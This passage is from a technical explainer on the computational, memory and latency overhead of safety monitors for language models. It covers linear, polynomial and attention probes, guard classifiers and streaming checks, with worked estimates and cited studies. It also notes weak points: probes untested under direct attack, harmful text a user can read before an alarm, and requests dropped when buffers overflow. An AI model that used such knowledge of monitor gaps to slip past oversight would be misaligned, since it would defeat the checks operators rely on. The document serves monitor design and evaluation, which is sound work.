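| One retrained layer | 4.25% | Similar to a classifier with 25% overhead |

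The retrained layer detected about as well as the classifier a quarter of the host's size, with roughly a sixth of the assumed computation. The study's summary calls the retrained layer better, but its results section calls the two similar. Training more layers, up to the last 16, did not clearly improve detection.

The overhead figures for the reuse methods are less reliable than the detection results. Anthropic does not disclose its models' architecture, so most of these figures are illustrative. The 0.1% for a probe is about 100 times what the formula gives for an all-layer probe on the illustrative host. The 4.25% for the retrained layer equals the sum of 3% for processing an added question and 1.25% for one layer out of 80, although the study doesn't give this breakdown.

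The added question takes a lot of compute because the full host has to process it. In the illustrative deployment, a 30-token question adds 2% to the host's 1,500 tokens, and one retrained layer would bring the total overhead to a little over 3%. A longer prompt would reduce the percentage, while a short prompt with a short answer could raise it considerably.

The two probes that need the least computation differ greatly in detection because they combine tokens differently. One averages over the whole prompt, which dilutes harmful content that takes up only a small part of a long prompt. The other scores each token separately, smooths the scores and keeps the highest value. This second method detects harmful content better and needs almost the same amount of computation.

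Later results from Anthropic are more favourable to probes. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe that read all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed a small external classifier and almost matched one built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The test used about 7,000 exchanges from people attacking the safeguards. Attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time against the all-layer probe, and more often against probes that read fewer layers. The researchers attribute much of the improvement to changes in training, including smoothing the scores over 16 tokens. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

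Both sets of results are limited because the 2025 study did not attack the probes or the retrained layer directly, and the later comparison also used a fixed collection of attacks. A monitor built into the host might fail along with it if an attack distorts the activations they share. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues acknowledge that probes could be relatively weaker under direct attack.

### Polynomial probes

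A linear probe can't respond to combinations, such as two activations that signal harm only when both are high. Oldfield and colleagues add terms that multiply activations together, in pairs for second-order terms, in triples for third-order terms, and so on.

Storing a weight for every combination would be impractical. At Gemma's width of 5,376 there are about 29 million ordered pairs and 155 billion ordered triples. The researchers use a compressed form instead:

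score = linear probe + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (z · uₖᵣ)ᵏ

For each order k from 2 to 5, the probe takes the dot product of the activation vector z with each of R learned vectors u, raises each result to the power k, and sums them using the weights λ. With R = 64, each added order takes about 64 times the computation of the linear probe. The full probe, with all five orders, has about 1.38 million weights, compared with 5,377 for the linear one.

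The paper counts a multiplication and an addition together as one FLOP, so its figures need doubling to fit the formulas above. After doubling, the full probe takes about 2.8 million FLOP per evaluation, or 0.005% of what the 27-billion-parameter host needs for one token. The researchers average the activations over the prompt before applying the probe, so it runs once per prompt instead of once per token, and the real overhead is much lower than 0.005%.

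The extra terms improved detection a little. On WildGuardMix, a dataset that includes many prompts designed to evade safeguards, the F1 score on Gemma rose from 86.9 with the linear probe to 88.5 with the polynomial probe. An ordinary neural network with the same number of weights as the polynomial probe scored 88.2. For some kinds of harmful prompt, including requests for private information about individuals, the polynomial probe's accuracy was almost 10 percentage points higher than the linear probe's.

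Llama Guard 3, an external classifier with 8 billion parameters, scored 76.9 on the same test. But the researchers had trained the probes on examples from the same dataset, and datasets define harm differently, so this doesn't show that probes are better in general. When they tested the same probes on ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, the linear probe's F1 score was 46.3 and the polynomial probe's was 57.7.

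The better argument for the polynomial probe's extra computation may be that it raised fewer false alarms on ToxicChat. It flagged 8.0% of the harmless prompts, while the linear probe flagged 12.5%. If each alarm sends the exchange to the illustrative 8-billion-parameter classifier, the reduction of 4.5 percentage points would save about 0.5% of the host's computation. The full polynomial probe would use about a hundredth of that, even if it ran on every token.

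An operator can also stop the calculation early. The probe evaluates the linear part first and adds further terms only while the score remains uncertain. With suitable thresholds, this gave about the same F1 score as the full polynomial with only slightly more computation than the linear probe. The absolute saving is tiny because even the full polynomial needs so little computation. Higher orders did not always help, and the scores levelled off in tests up to the tenth order.

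### Six monitors on one host

Published comparisons of probes and text monitors often use different hosts and test data. Guan and colleagues avoided this in September 2026 by running four probes and two text monitors on responses from the same host, Qwen2.5-32B. In one test, each monitor scored every response at 32-character intervals as it grew. The table gives the FLOP each monitor adds to an average interaction, the fraction of harmful responses it detected and the fraction of safe responses that set off at least one alarm.

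| Monitor | Added FLOP per interaction | Harmful responses detected | Safe responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token probe | 10,200 | 61.8% | 14.5% |
| Mean probe | 2.27 million | 90.8% | 8.1% |
| Rolling probe | 4.53 million | 91.3% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe | 9.05 million | 82.4% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion parameters | 3.42 trillion | 94.8% | 5.8% |
| Fine-tuned monitor, 7 billion parameters | 6.99 trillion | 57.5% | 16.3% |

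The rolling probe averages its scores over 16 tokens at a time and keeps the highest average. The attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily.

These figures exclude the host model's own computation, which can be estimated with the 2N rule. A 32-billion-parameter model needs about 28 trillion FLOP for 442 tokens. Qwen3Guard's overhead is therefore about 12%, the larger text monitor's is about 25% and the rolling probe's is about 0.00002%. The paper calculates its FLOP figures from formulas rather than measuring them on hardware.

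In the earlier illustrative deployment, the classifier needed an estimated 12,000 times as much computation as the probe. Here the ratio is roughly 760,000, mostly because these probes read only one layer, while the illustrative probe reads all of them. Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers, and 760,000 divided by 64 is about 12,000.

More computation did not reliably improve detection. The 7-billion-parameter monitor used twice as much computation as Qwen3Guard. The two performed almost equally on complete responses, but the larger monitor did far worse on partial ones. Qwen3Guard was built for streaming, whereas the researchers trained the larger monitor only on complete responses. The attention probe also used twice as much computation as the rolling probe and detected less.

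The choice between the two strongest monitors, Qwen3Guard and the rolling probe, depends on what an operator values. Qwen3Guard caught slightly more harmful responses and usually caught them sooner, with a median first alarm 3.4% of the way through the response, compared with 14.3% for the probe. The probe raised fewer false alarms on the test's 172 safe responses, about 3 compared with Qwen3Guard's 10, but these counts are too small to settle which monitor has the lower false-alarm rate.

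The FLOP figures for the text monitors are also for a single pass over the finished interaction. Reproducing the streaming test without a cache would require many passes, which would raise the text monitors' overhead as described above. In another experiment, the researchers obtained activations for the probes by replaying the output of a 1.5-billion-parameter host through the 32-billion-parameter model. Running a monitor that way all the time would add more than 2,000% overhead.

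### Why equal operation counts can take unequal time

A FLOP count measures only arithmetic, but a processor can spend more time reading data from memory. Suppose an accelerator can perform 500 trillion FLOP per second and read 3 trillion bytes per second from its memory. The illustrative classifier has 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, or 16 billion bytes, so reading them once takes 5.3 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.03 milliseconds.

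When the classifier reads a 1,500-token exchange, it can process the tokens in parallel, fetching each weight once and using it for all 1,500. Arithmetic is the bottleneck, and it takes 48 milliseconds. If the classifier then writes 300 tokens of reasoning, it has to fetch all the weights again for each token. Writing takes 1.6 seconds, even though it requires only a fifth as many FLOP as reading.

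Batching narrows the gap, but this hypothetical accelerator would have to generate text for about 170 requests at once before the arithmetic took as long as the memory traffic. A busy service might have that many requests running on its host, but probably not on a reviewer that checks only a few suspicious conversations at a time.

The structure of the calculation also affects how long a probe takes to run. Oldfield and colleagues timed their polynomial probes against small neural networks with the same number of weights. The neural networks were faster at the smallest batch sizes. At medium and large batch sizes, the two took about the same time, but the polynomial probes were faster with 32-bit numbers.

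For very small monitors, the FLOP count can be almost irrelevant, because starting any operation on an accelerator typically takes a few microseconds, however small the operation is. The all-layer probe on the illustrative host needs 1.3 million FLOP per token, which the hypothetical accelerator could finish in about 3 nanoseconds. But launching a separate calculation for each of the 80 layers, at 5 microseconds each, would take 0.4 milliseconds per token. For a host that takes 100 milliseconds per token, that adds 0.4% to the time, about 400 times the FLOP-based estimate. Collecting the activations and scoring them all in one operation would avoid most of the delay.

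## Estimating memory and lost serving capacity

The classifier in the illustrative deployment adds 11.4% to the host model's computation, but it can reduce the number of requests the server handles at once by 35%. The two models share accelerator memory, and even a small model can need a large key-value cache.

### The memory budget

A monitor's memory has four parts:

monitor memory = weights + key-value cache + stored activations + detector state

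The weights take the same amount of memory however many requests are running. The cache and stored activations grow with the number and length of requests. Detector state is anything else the monitor keeps, such as a running score for each conversation or statistics from its training data.

The number of requests that fit in memory at once is

concurrent requests = (total memory − host weights − monitor's fixed memory) / (host cache per request + monitor's memory per request)

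Suppose both models in the illustrative deployment have 8 key-value heads of width 128, and the classifier has 32 layers. The host's cache then takes 327,680 bytes per token by the formula given earlier (2 × 80 layers × 8 heads × width 128 × 2 bytes), or about 0.49 GB for a 1,500-token request. The host's weights take 140 GB of the 320 GB, leaving 180 GB, which can hold the caches for 366 requests.

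The classifier's weights take another 16 GB. If the classifier monitors every request as the answer streams, it also needs its own cache, which takes 131,072 bytes per token, or about 0.20 GB per request. Each request then needs 0.69 GB in total, so the remaining 164 GB has room for 238 requests at once.

The classifier's weights account for 33 of the 128 lost requests, and its cache accounts for the other 95. With 238 requests running, that cache takes 47 GB, almost three times as much as the weights. The classifier has about a ninth of the host's parameters, but its cache is 40% as large because cache size depends on the number of layers and key-value heads. An estimate that counts only the weights would give a 9% loss of capacity instead of 35%.

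These counts are approximate because servers also reserve memory for temporary calculations, which lowers the counts, and requests that have just started need less than their full 1,500 tokens of cache, which raises them. The lost capacity matters only when traffic is heavy enough to fill the memory, so it would not affect a service that never has more than 200 requests running at once.

### Ways to recover capacity

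The table shows how the result changes with the arrangement. All rows use 1,500-token requests.

| Arrangement | Concurrent requests | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 366 | |
| Classifier follows prompt and output | 238 | −35% |
| Same, with 4-bit classifier weights | 255 | −30% |
| Same, with an 8-bit classifier cache | 278 | −24% |
| Classifier follows the output only | 294 | −20% |
| Classifier checks finished exchanges, ten at a time | 329 | −10% |
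| Classifier on a separate 80 GB accelerator | 325 | −11% |
| Same, with 4-bit classifier weights | 366 | none |

Storing the classifier's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 saves 12 GB but recovers capacity for only 17 requests when the models share memory. Halving the precision of the classifier's cache recovers capacity for 40. Compressing the host's weights to 4 bits raises capacity to 579 requests without the monitor and 390 with it, so the monitor still reduces capacity by 33%. Even a classifier whose weights took no memory would reduce capacity by 29% if it kept a cache for every request.

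A shorter context doesn't reduce the percentage either. With 500-token requests, the server has room for 1,098 requests without the monitor and 714 with it, again a loss of 35%, because both caches shrink by the same proportion. The percentage falls only if the classifier reads less text than the host. The classifier could skip the prompt, but it would then miss harm that depends on the prompt.

A separate accelerator adds 25% to the hardware. It has more processing power than the classifier needs, but with 16-bit weights it only has enough memory to follow 325 requests. Following all 366 would take 88 GB. Compressing the weights to 4 bits reduces this to 76 GB, which fits. Adding copies of the shared deployment until it could again hold 366 requests would take about 54% more hardware, so the separate accelerator is the better choice here if memory is what limits the service.

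Blum, Silberstein and David (*OrigaMI*, 2026) measured lost concurrency on hardware like the example's. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on four 80 GB accelerators with five sparse autoencoders, networks that turn activations into readable features. The autoencoders took 11.5 GB on each accelerator. With 6,000-token prompts and 6,000-token answers, the server handled about 35 requests at once. Switching off the autoencoders' computation let the server complete requests 12% faster. Returning their memory to the cache improved the rate by another 20% and raised concurrency to about 50.

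The formula predicts this result well. The autoencoders' combined 46 GB could hold the cache for about 140,000 tokens. Each request in this test grows from 6,000 to 12,000 tokens, averaging 9,000, so that memory could hold 15 or 16 more requests, close to the roughly 15 that the server gained.

### What probes and other detectors keep

A linear probe's weights take 16 kilobytes for one layer of the illustrative host, or 1.3 megabytes for all 80. Each request adds a running score of a few bytes, so neither version would use enough memory to displace a request.

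An attention probe seems to need more memory, because it weights every token in the text before combining them. For each token, it calculates a score s, which determines the token's weight, and a value v, which is evidence of harm. The output is a weighted average:

A = Σ eˢ v / Σ eˢ

Kramár and colleagues show that the probe can update this average without keeping earlier tokens. Let Z be the sum of eˢ so far. When a new token arrives, the probe calculates

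new Z = Z + eˢ

new A = A + (eˢ / new Z) × (v − A)

Suppose the first token has eˢ = 1 and v = 1, so Z and A are both 1. If the next token has eˢ = 3 and v = 5, Z becomes 4 and A becomes 1 + (3/4) × 4 = 4. Computing the weighted average of both tokens from scratch gives the same answer, (1 × 1 + 3 × 5) / 4 = 4.

The probe therefore stores two numbers for each *head* (a separate set of learned weights with its own average). It stores Z as a logarithm because Z can grow too large for the computer's number format. At 32 bits per number, a probe with ten heads needs 80 bytes per request, however long the conversation is. The shortcut works because the probe compares every token with the same learned vector. In the host's attention layers, each new token has its own vector that must be compared with all the earlier tokens, so the host has to keep its cache.

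A similar method works for the probe that Kramár and colleagues used in most of their experiments, which calculates a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest. It only needs to store the last ten tokens' scores and values and the highest average so far.

Some detectors store much more. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses a monitor built from a 137-million-parameter version of GPT-2, whose weights take about 0.27 GB at 16 bits each. To recognise unfamiliar attacks, the monitor measures how far a prompt's activations lie from the averages for known safe and unsafe prompts. This requires a covariance matrix, a table of how each activation varies with every other, whose size grows with the square of the model's width. At GPT-2's width of 768, the matrix takes about 2.4 MB with 32-bit numbers. A matrix for one layer of the illustrative host would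 take 268 MB, and matrices for all 80 layers would take 21 GB, more than the 8-billion-parameter classifier's weights.

Some monitors read attention maps, which grow with the square of the text's length because each map records how much weight every token gives to every other. *CausalGaze* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines such maps with activations to detect false statements. For a 1,500-token request, one map has 2.25 million entries and takes 4.5 MB at 16 bits per entry. If the illustrative host has 64 attention heads in each layer, a full set of maps would take 23 GB for that request.

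Fast serving software doesn't write these maps to memory. Blum and colleagues modified the attention calculation to save only scores above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, it saves at most 100 scores per token, because each token's scores add up to one. For a 16,000-token text, this limits one map to 1.6 million scores instead of 256 million, although the calculation temporarily needs space for 16 times as many candidates. In a test with 16,000-token prompts, saving scores this way reduced throughput by 5.2%, compared with 19.9% for recalculating them separately.

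### Storing activations

Storing activations takes far more space than storing a score. At a width of 4,096 and 2 bytes per number, the activations for one million tokens take 8.2 GB per layer. At the illustrative host's width of 8,192, they take 16.4 GB per layer, or 1.3 TB for all 80 layers.

During serving, one layer's activations for a 1,500-token request take 25 MB, which is 5% of the request's key-value cache. The activations from all 80 layers take almost 2 GB, four times the size of the cache. If a monitor kept them all on the accelerators until the answer was complete, the server would have room for 73 requests instead of 366.

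A monitor can avoid this by summarising activations as the host produces them. *STONIC* (2026), a method for profiling the values that language models express, saves four vectors per layer: those for the last prompt token, the first output token and the last output token, plus an average over the output. On the illustrative host, these would take about 5 megabytes per request, however long the answer is, but nobody could later use them to train a probe that needs every token's activations.

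Probe training often needs stored activations. Kramár and colleagues recommend storing activations on disk for probes that read one layer, because researchers can then try many probe designs without running the host model again. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic instead regenerate activations during training, because their probes read many layers, which multiplies the storage needed and the time to load the activations.

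Activations from long prompts are difficult to store even for one layer. The long test prompts in the Gemini study averaged more than 900,000 tokens, so at a width of 4,096 and 16 bits per number, ten prompts of about that length would fill an 80 GB accelerator. The full set of long-context activations did not fit in the memory of Google's accelerators, so the team had to keep moving data in and out. This made training cost 22 times as much as with short prompts, even with a custom loading system that improved accelerator use about fivefold.

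An attention probe trained only on short prompts missed 88% of attacks hidden in long ones, while a probe trained on both missed 1.3%. But better probe designs achieved similar overall results without long training prompts. One design found by an automated search had a weighted error of 2.53%, compared with 2.38% for the probe with long-context training. The factor of 22 applies only to training the probe, not to running it.

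### Getting activations out of a serving engine

Common serving software often doesn't provide the activations that a probe needs. According to *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026), vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, does not give ordinary users access to hidden states. The paper describes a plug-in that adds this access.

One workaround is to replay each finished conversation through a second copy of the model. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), a thesis on predicting whether generated code is correct, uses this method and processes one conversation at a time, which lowers throughput. In production, the extra pass would add about 100% overhead.

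The other option, copying activations out while the host runs, can also be slow. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026), saving activations during decoding slowed generation substantially and was the most computationally demanding part of the study. Generation and extraction took between several weeks and several months, and the stored files took up about 3 TB.

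*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of copying activations to a server's main memory. Their library, DMI-Lib, copies activations to a small buffer on the accelerator, then transfers them in the background while the host continues. The tests used models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

| Engine and method | Data copied | Measured effect |
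|---|---|---|
| vLLM with vLLM Hook v0 | Hidden states from every layer | Time to first token 10 to 15 times as long |
| TensorRT-LLM with its debugging interface | Hidden states from every layer | Time per output token about twice that of plain vLLM |
| vLLM with DMI-Lib | Hidden states from every layer | About 6% average overhead at moderate load |
| Hugging Face, extracting at each step | Hidden states and output scores | 20% to 43% overhead |
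| Hugging Face with DMI-Lib | Hidden states and output scores | 1% to 3% overhead |
| Hugging Face with standard PyTorch hooks | Seven points in every layer | 34% to 60% overhead |
| Hugging Face with DMI-Lib | Seven points in every layer | 0.4% to 7% overhead |

The slow methods make the host processor wait for each copy to finish. Some also prevent the engine from using *CUDA graphs*, recorded sequences of operations that the accelerator can replay without the host launching each one. The vLLM Hook figure is for an old version of the plug-in. Ko and colleagues have since redesigned it to preserve CUDA graphs, and they describe the remaining decoding overhead as small. The TensorRT-LLM comparison is also imperfect because it includes any difference in speed between the two engines.

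DMI-Lib's buffer takes memory from the host. With a 2 GB buffer on an 80 GB accelerator, the largest batch that a 14-billion-parameter model could handle fell from 124 requests to 116. In a configuration without compiler optimisations, it fell from 183 to 180.

Any buffer will eventually fill if the host keeps producing activations faster than the connection to main memory can carry them. At 10,000 tokens per second, exporting all the illustrative host's layers would move 13 GB per second, compared with 0.16 GB for a single layer. Yu and colleagues created an overload by copying data from 325 points, including full attention maps, while the host processed prompts. Overhead rose to between 575% and 726%, and a larger buffer only delayed the slowdown. In one test, discarding the data from some requests reduced the overhead from 692% to 56%. A researcher collecting samples might accept the lost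 data, but a safety monitor would miss whatever happened in those requests.

Running the probe inside the engine avoids most of the copying, since only the score has to leave the accelerator. OrigaMI, which Blum and colleagues built on vLLM, works this way. Nine lightweight tools, including probes and programs that alter the host's activations, reduced throughput by an average of 1.84% when run one at a time. A probe on a single layer was among those that reduced it least. Six tools running together reduced throughput by 9.7%, so small overheads can add up when an operator uses many monitors.

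In the same tests, two research libraries for reading and altering activations, NNsight and TransformerLens, reduced throughput by at least 85%. Yu and colleagues measured a much smaller overhead for NNsight, between 21% and 71%, probably because they compared it with Hugging Face's slower software, while Blum and colleagues compared it with vLLM at full load. An operator who serves a model with vLLM should expect a reduction closer to the one Blum and colleagues measured.

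## Estimating the delay users see

In the illustrative deployment, the same 8-billion-parameter classifier can add either nothing or almost six seconds to the wait for the first word of an answer, depending on when it runs. Traffic also affects the delay, because requests to a busy server wait in a queue, and a monitor that slows the server makes the queue longer.

### Where the monitor sits

The estimates below assume that the classifier runs on its own accelerator at the hypothetical speeds used earlier (500 trillion FLOP and 3 trillion bytes per second). They exclude queues and network delays. If the host's four accelerators run at the same speeds and share the work perfectly, they process a 1,000-token prompt in 70 milliseconds and generate a token every 11.7 milliseconds. A 500-token answer takes 5.9 seconds.

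Let F be the host's time to first token, t its time per output token, n the number of output tokens, k the number of tokens in a chunk, and D the time one check takes. D differs between the rows because the classifier processes a different amount of text in each.

| When the classifier runs | Added wait for the first text | Added wait for the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| On the prompt, before the host starts | D = 32 ms | D = 32 ms |
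| On the prompt, while the host reads it | max(0, D − F) = 0 | 0 |
| On each ten-token chunk of output | (k − 1)t + D = 110 ms | D = 5 ms |
| On the finished answer, before the user sees any of it | (n − 1)t + D = 5.9 s | D = 48 ms |
| After the user has the answer | 0 | 0 |

A monitor that runs before the host delays every request by its full running time. But when it blocks a prompt, the host spends no compute on that prompt, as the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis points out on a page made in partnership with NVIDIA.

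When the monitor and the host model run in parallel, the monitor delays the first text only if it takes longer than the host's time to first token. The example classifier finishes sooner than that, so it adds no delay. If it generated 300 tokens of reasoning before its verdict, it would take 1.63 seconds and delay the first text by 1.56 seconds. The full answer would still arrive on time, because the host would keep generating text while the monitor ran, and the software could release the stored text all at once. Running the monitor on the host's processors would remove much of the benefit of running in parallel, because processing a prompt already keeps their arithmetic units busy.

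A monitor that explains its verdicts can reduce D by giving the verdict first. *Protect* (2025) describes a monitor that writes a label and then an explanation, so the surrounding software can act as soon as the label arrives. The median time to the label was 65 milliseconds for text and 107 milliseconds for images.

With chunked checking, most of the wait for the first text comes from filling the first chunk. In the example, the host takes 105 of the 110 milliseconds to write nine more tokens. Chunks of 50 tokens would raise the wait to 577 milliseconds but need only a fifth as many checks.

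The 5-millisecond figure for the whole answer assumes that each check finishes before the next chunk is ready. If checks take longer than that, they fall behind. For M chunks,

added wait for the whole answer = D + (M − 1) × max(0, D − kt)

The earlier *SentGuard* example comes from replaying stored answers at different speeds. The added wait stays at 36 milliseconds up to 160 tokens per second. At 320 tokens per second, the host writes a chunk in about 31 milliseconds, so the 36-millisecond checks fall behind. For 16 chunks, the formula gives 107 milliseconds. The published figure is 102.5 milliseconds, which matches the formula with 14 delays instead of 15.

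Some monitors run as part of each decoding step, so they can't overlap with the host. The per-token monitor in *ADTGuard* (2026) added about 2.3 milliseconds per generated token to Qwen3-8B on an NVIDIA A800. The tests used answers of 512 or 1,024 tokens, and the delay per token stayed about the same across input lengths. At that rate, a 500-token answer takes about 1.2 seconds longer.

Like a check after delivery, a monitor that checks a live stream without holding text back may let the user see harmful text before flagging it. The example host would write another 171 tokens during a two-second review.

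*Predict, Don't React* counts a streaming monitor's alarm as on time if it comes before the end of the sentence in which the answer first becomes unsafe. Of 813 harmful answers, the paper's 8-billion-parameter monitor flagged 92.6% on time and 2.5% late, and missed the rest. Without a buffer, a user could still read most of the unsafe sentence before an on-time alarm.

### What early stopping saves

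A monitor that stops a harmful answer partway through saves the host from generating the rest. On one test set, SentGuard raised its first alarm after an average of 4.7% of the answer, saving 451 tokens per harmful answer. On another, it did so after 26.7%, saving 64 tokens. This saves little in ordinary traffic. If 1% of requests led to harmful answers, saving even 451 tokens on each would average 4.5 tokens per request, less than 1% of the illustrative host's output.

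False alarms could easily outweigh that saving. SentGuard wrongly flagged an average of 7.4% of safe answers across five test sets. If the host had to write a new 500-token answer after each of these alarms, it would write an average of 37 extra tokens per request. Everyday traffic probably contains fewer borderline cases than the test sets, but the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 1% for early stopping to save work overall.

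The saving can be much larger when an attacker tries to make the host write endlessly. In *Beyond Content Safety*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that reads the host's reasoning one step at a time and stops the host if it finds an error or a loop. The monitor, a general-purpose language model (GPT-4o in the attack tests), runs alongside the host. One attack kept an 8-billion-parameter host running for 428 seconds without the monitor and less than 4 seconds with it.

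Another attack plants false reasoning steps in the prompt so that the host reaches a wrong answer without writing much more than usual. For DeepSeek-V3.2 answering school maths problems, the paper reports a latency amplification of 1.04, meaning that the time under attack was 1.04 times the time without an attack. This figure does not measure the monitor's overhead on ordinary requests.

The paper may also have used a different baseline from the one it defines. It gives an amplification of 0.01 for the 428-second attack, which matches the 4 seconds the attack took with the monitor divided by the 428 seconds it took without it. If the 1.04 was calculated the same way, the monitor made an attacked request 4% slower. Wang and colleagues timed the monitor only under attack, so neither interpretation gives the delay on normal traffic.

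The monitor can also make an attack worse. It waits for a blank line before checking a step, and in one case the host wrote a long loop without any. The monitor received the whole loop as a single step and took so long to quote it that the total time rose from 41.9 to 50.1 seconds. The paper suggests limiting the number of tokens per step, which would avoid this.

### Slow checks and the tail

The more checks a service runs on each request, the more likely it is that at least one will be slow. If it runs five independent checks, the probability that all five stay within their own p99 latency is 0.99⁵, or 95.1%, so at least one check exceeds its p99 on about 4.9% of requests. For only 1% of requests to have a check that exceeds its time limit, each check would need to meet its limit on 99.8% of requests.

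Adding the p99 latencies of the five checks usually overestimates the p99 of the total. Suppose each check normally takes 20 milliseconds but takes 300 milliseconds on 2% of requests, so its p99 is 300 milliseconds. If the checks run one after another and slow down independently, 9.6% of requests have at least one slow check but only 0.4% have two or more. The p99 of the total is therefore 380 milliseconds, compared with a sum of 1,500.

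Running the five checks in parallel reduces the p99 to 300 milliseconds, the same as for a single check. But the p95 still rises, from 20 milliseconds for one check to 300 for five, because the service has to wait for the slowest check.

Checks are often not independent, because a long prompt or a busy server can slow them all at once. If all five were slow on the same 2% of requests, fewer users would notice a delay, but those users would wait 1,500 milliseconds if the checks ran in sequence.

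A streaming monitor that checks every ten tokens runs 50 checks on a 500-token answer. If their latencies are independent, 39% of such answers will contain at least one check slower than the p99. The effect is often small, because a slow check that finishes before the next chunk is ready delays only its own chunk.

Published averages can hide some very slow requests, even for a small monitor. In *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a text-embedding model followed by a simple classifier took a median of 41 milliseconds per prompt on a Tesla T4, an older data-centre processor, at batch size one. The mean was 53 milliseconds and the p99 was 326. The measurements included data conversion, irregular scheduling on the processor and pauses while the software freed memory. They covered only 100 prompts, so the p99 depends on the one or two slowest requests and could change considerably in a second run.

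### How load multiplies the delay

On a busy server, a monitor that adds 10% to the work can almost double the response time. The simplest model of this is a single server that handles one request at a time. If S is the average service time and ρ the load (the fraction of time the server is busy), then

mean response time = S / (1 − ρ)

Response time here means waiting time plus service time. With a service time of 100 milliseconds and a load of 80%, the mean response time is 500 milliseconds, including 400 milliseconds in the queue. A monitor that adds 10% to the service time raises it to 110 milliseconds. The same traffic now keeps the server busy 88% of the time, so the mean response time rises to 110 / 0.12, or about 917 milliseconds.

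| Load before the monitor | Mean response before | Mean response with 10% more work |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 143 ms | 164 ms |
| 50% | 200 ms | 244 ms |
| 80% | 500 ms | 917 ms |
| 90% | 1,000 ms | 11,000 ms |
| 95% | 2,000 ms | Grows without limit |

In the last row, requests arrive faster than the server can finish them, so the queue keeps growing. If the example classifier ran on the same processors as the host, its 11.4% overhead would raise the mean response time at 80% load to just over one second.

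The formula assumes that requests arrive randomly and independently, that their service times follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few very long), and that the server handles them in order of arrival. Under these assumptions, the p99 response time is about 4.6 times the mean, so it would rise from 2.3 to 4.2 seconds at 80% load.

More regular service times shorten the queue. For any distribution,

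mean response time = S + S × ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2

where c is the standard deviation of the service time divided by its mean. The exponential distribution has c = 1, which gives the first formula. If every request took exactly the same time, c would be 0, and the mean response would rise from 300 to 513 milliseconds. A monitor can also increase c, for example by sending a few requests to a slow reviewer, and this lengthens the queue even for requests that the reviewer never sees.

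Restoring the original response time takes more than 10% extra hardware, even though the overhead is 10%. With 110-millisecond requests, the mean response time returns to 500 milliseconds when the load is reduced to 78%. Each server can then take 7.1 requests per second, down from 8, so the operator needs about 13% more servers to handle the same traffic.

A shared queue reduces the problem because each request can go to whichever server is free first. With ten servers at 80% load, the mean response takes about 120 milliseconds, and 10% more work raises it to about 166. That is a 38% increase, compared with 83% for a single server.

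The single-server formula can greatly overestimate the delay on a language-model server at moderate load, because these servers use continuous batching. While the server has spare capacity, a new request usually joins the batch at once and slows the others only slightly.

The formula is more useful once the batch is full and new requests must wait for a place. A monitor that takes up memory makes the batch fill sooner, as the estimate of lost concurrency showed. Real delays can be longer than the formula predicts, because many users may send requests at the same moment or resend them when the service is slow. An operator can use the formula to see how close a service is to long delays, but should measure the delay with realistic traffic before relying on a number.

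### Published timings

The simplest monitors add well under a millisecond. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (Sidik, Levi and Kimhi, 2026) timed two checks for AI agents. One uses fixed text patterns to search for secrets such as passwords and bank details, and the other repairs failed tool calls. Each check ran 10,000 times in a single-threaded loop with a mock model.

| Check | Mean | p99 |
|---|---|---|
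| None | 12 µs | 23 µs |
| Search for secrets, none removed | 241 µs | 352 µs |
| Search for secrets, one removed | 237 µs | 403 µs |
| Tool repair, no failure | 109 µs | 228 µs |
| Tool repair after a failure | 256 µs | 336 µs |

The search for secrets adds about 0.23 milliseconds, which no user would notice. The last row is less informative because a real repair calls a language model, and the mock model removes almost all of that delay. Running one thread at a time also avoids competition for the processor.

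Timings vary much more for guard models, which are external classifiers built for safety checks. *Llama Guard 4*, Meta's 12-billion-parameter classifier, takes 7.4 milliseconds per prompt in *Paved with True Intents* (2026), 62 in *RealGuard* (2026) and an average of 279 in *BabelSafe* (2026), about 38 times the lowest figure.

Much of this gap comes from what the papers measured. *BabelSafe* timed samples with the transformers library, a general-purpose tool that is slower than dedicated serving software. *Paved with True Intents* submitted all its test prompts to vLLM together and reported the time per prompt. That measures throughput, because many prompts were in progress at once.

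The same paper's result for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-120b shows why this can't be the delay for one user. The model wrote an average of 137 tokens per prompt, and the reported time was 24.7 milliseconds. To handle a single request in that time, it would have to write a token every 0.18 milliseconds, about 65 times as fast as the illustrative host. The reported time is still useful for capacity planning, because it means one processor can check about 40 prompts per second.

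The table lists the hardware for each result, and the last two rows show throughput. The probe timings come from *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026).

| Monitor | Hardware and conditions | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that shares the host's pass | RTX 3090 | 4 ms | *Harmful Intent* |
| Probe with its own pass | RTX 3090 | 26 ms | *Harmful Intent* |
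| Guard models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | RTX 3090 | 50 to 90 ms | *Harmful Intent* |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | One A100, transformers | 53 ms | *BabelSafe* |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | One A100, transformers | 111 ms | *BabelSafe* |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion parameters | One A100, transformers | 279 ms | *BabelSafe* |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion parameters | One RTX 6000 Pro, vLLM, one large batch | 7.4 ms per prompt | *Paved with True Intents* |
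| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One RTX 6000 Pro, vLLM, one large batch | 24.7 ms per prompt | *Paved with True Intents* |

The probe takes 4 milliseconds to extract the activations and score them. This is far longer than its arithmetic requires, so most of the time is probably software overhead.

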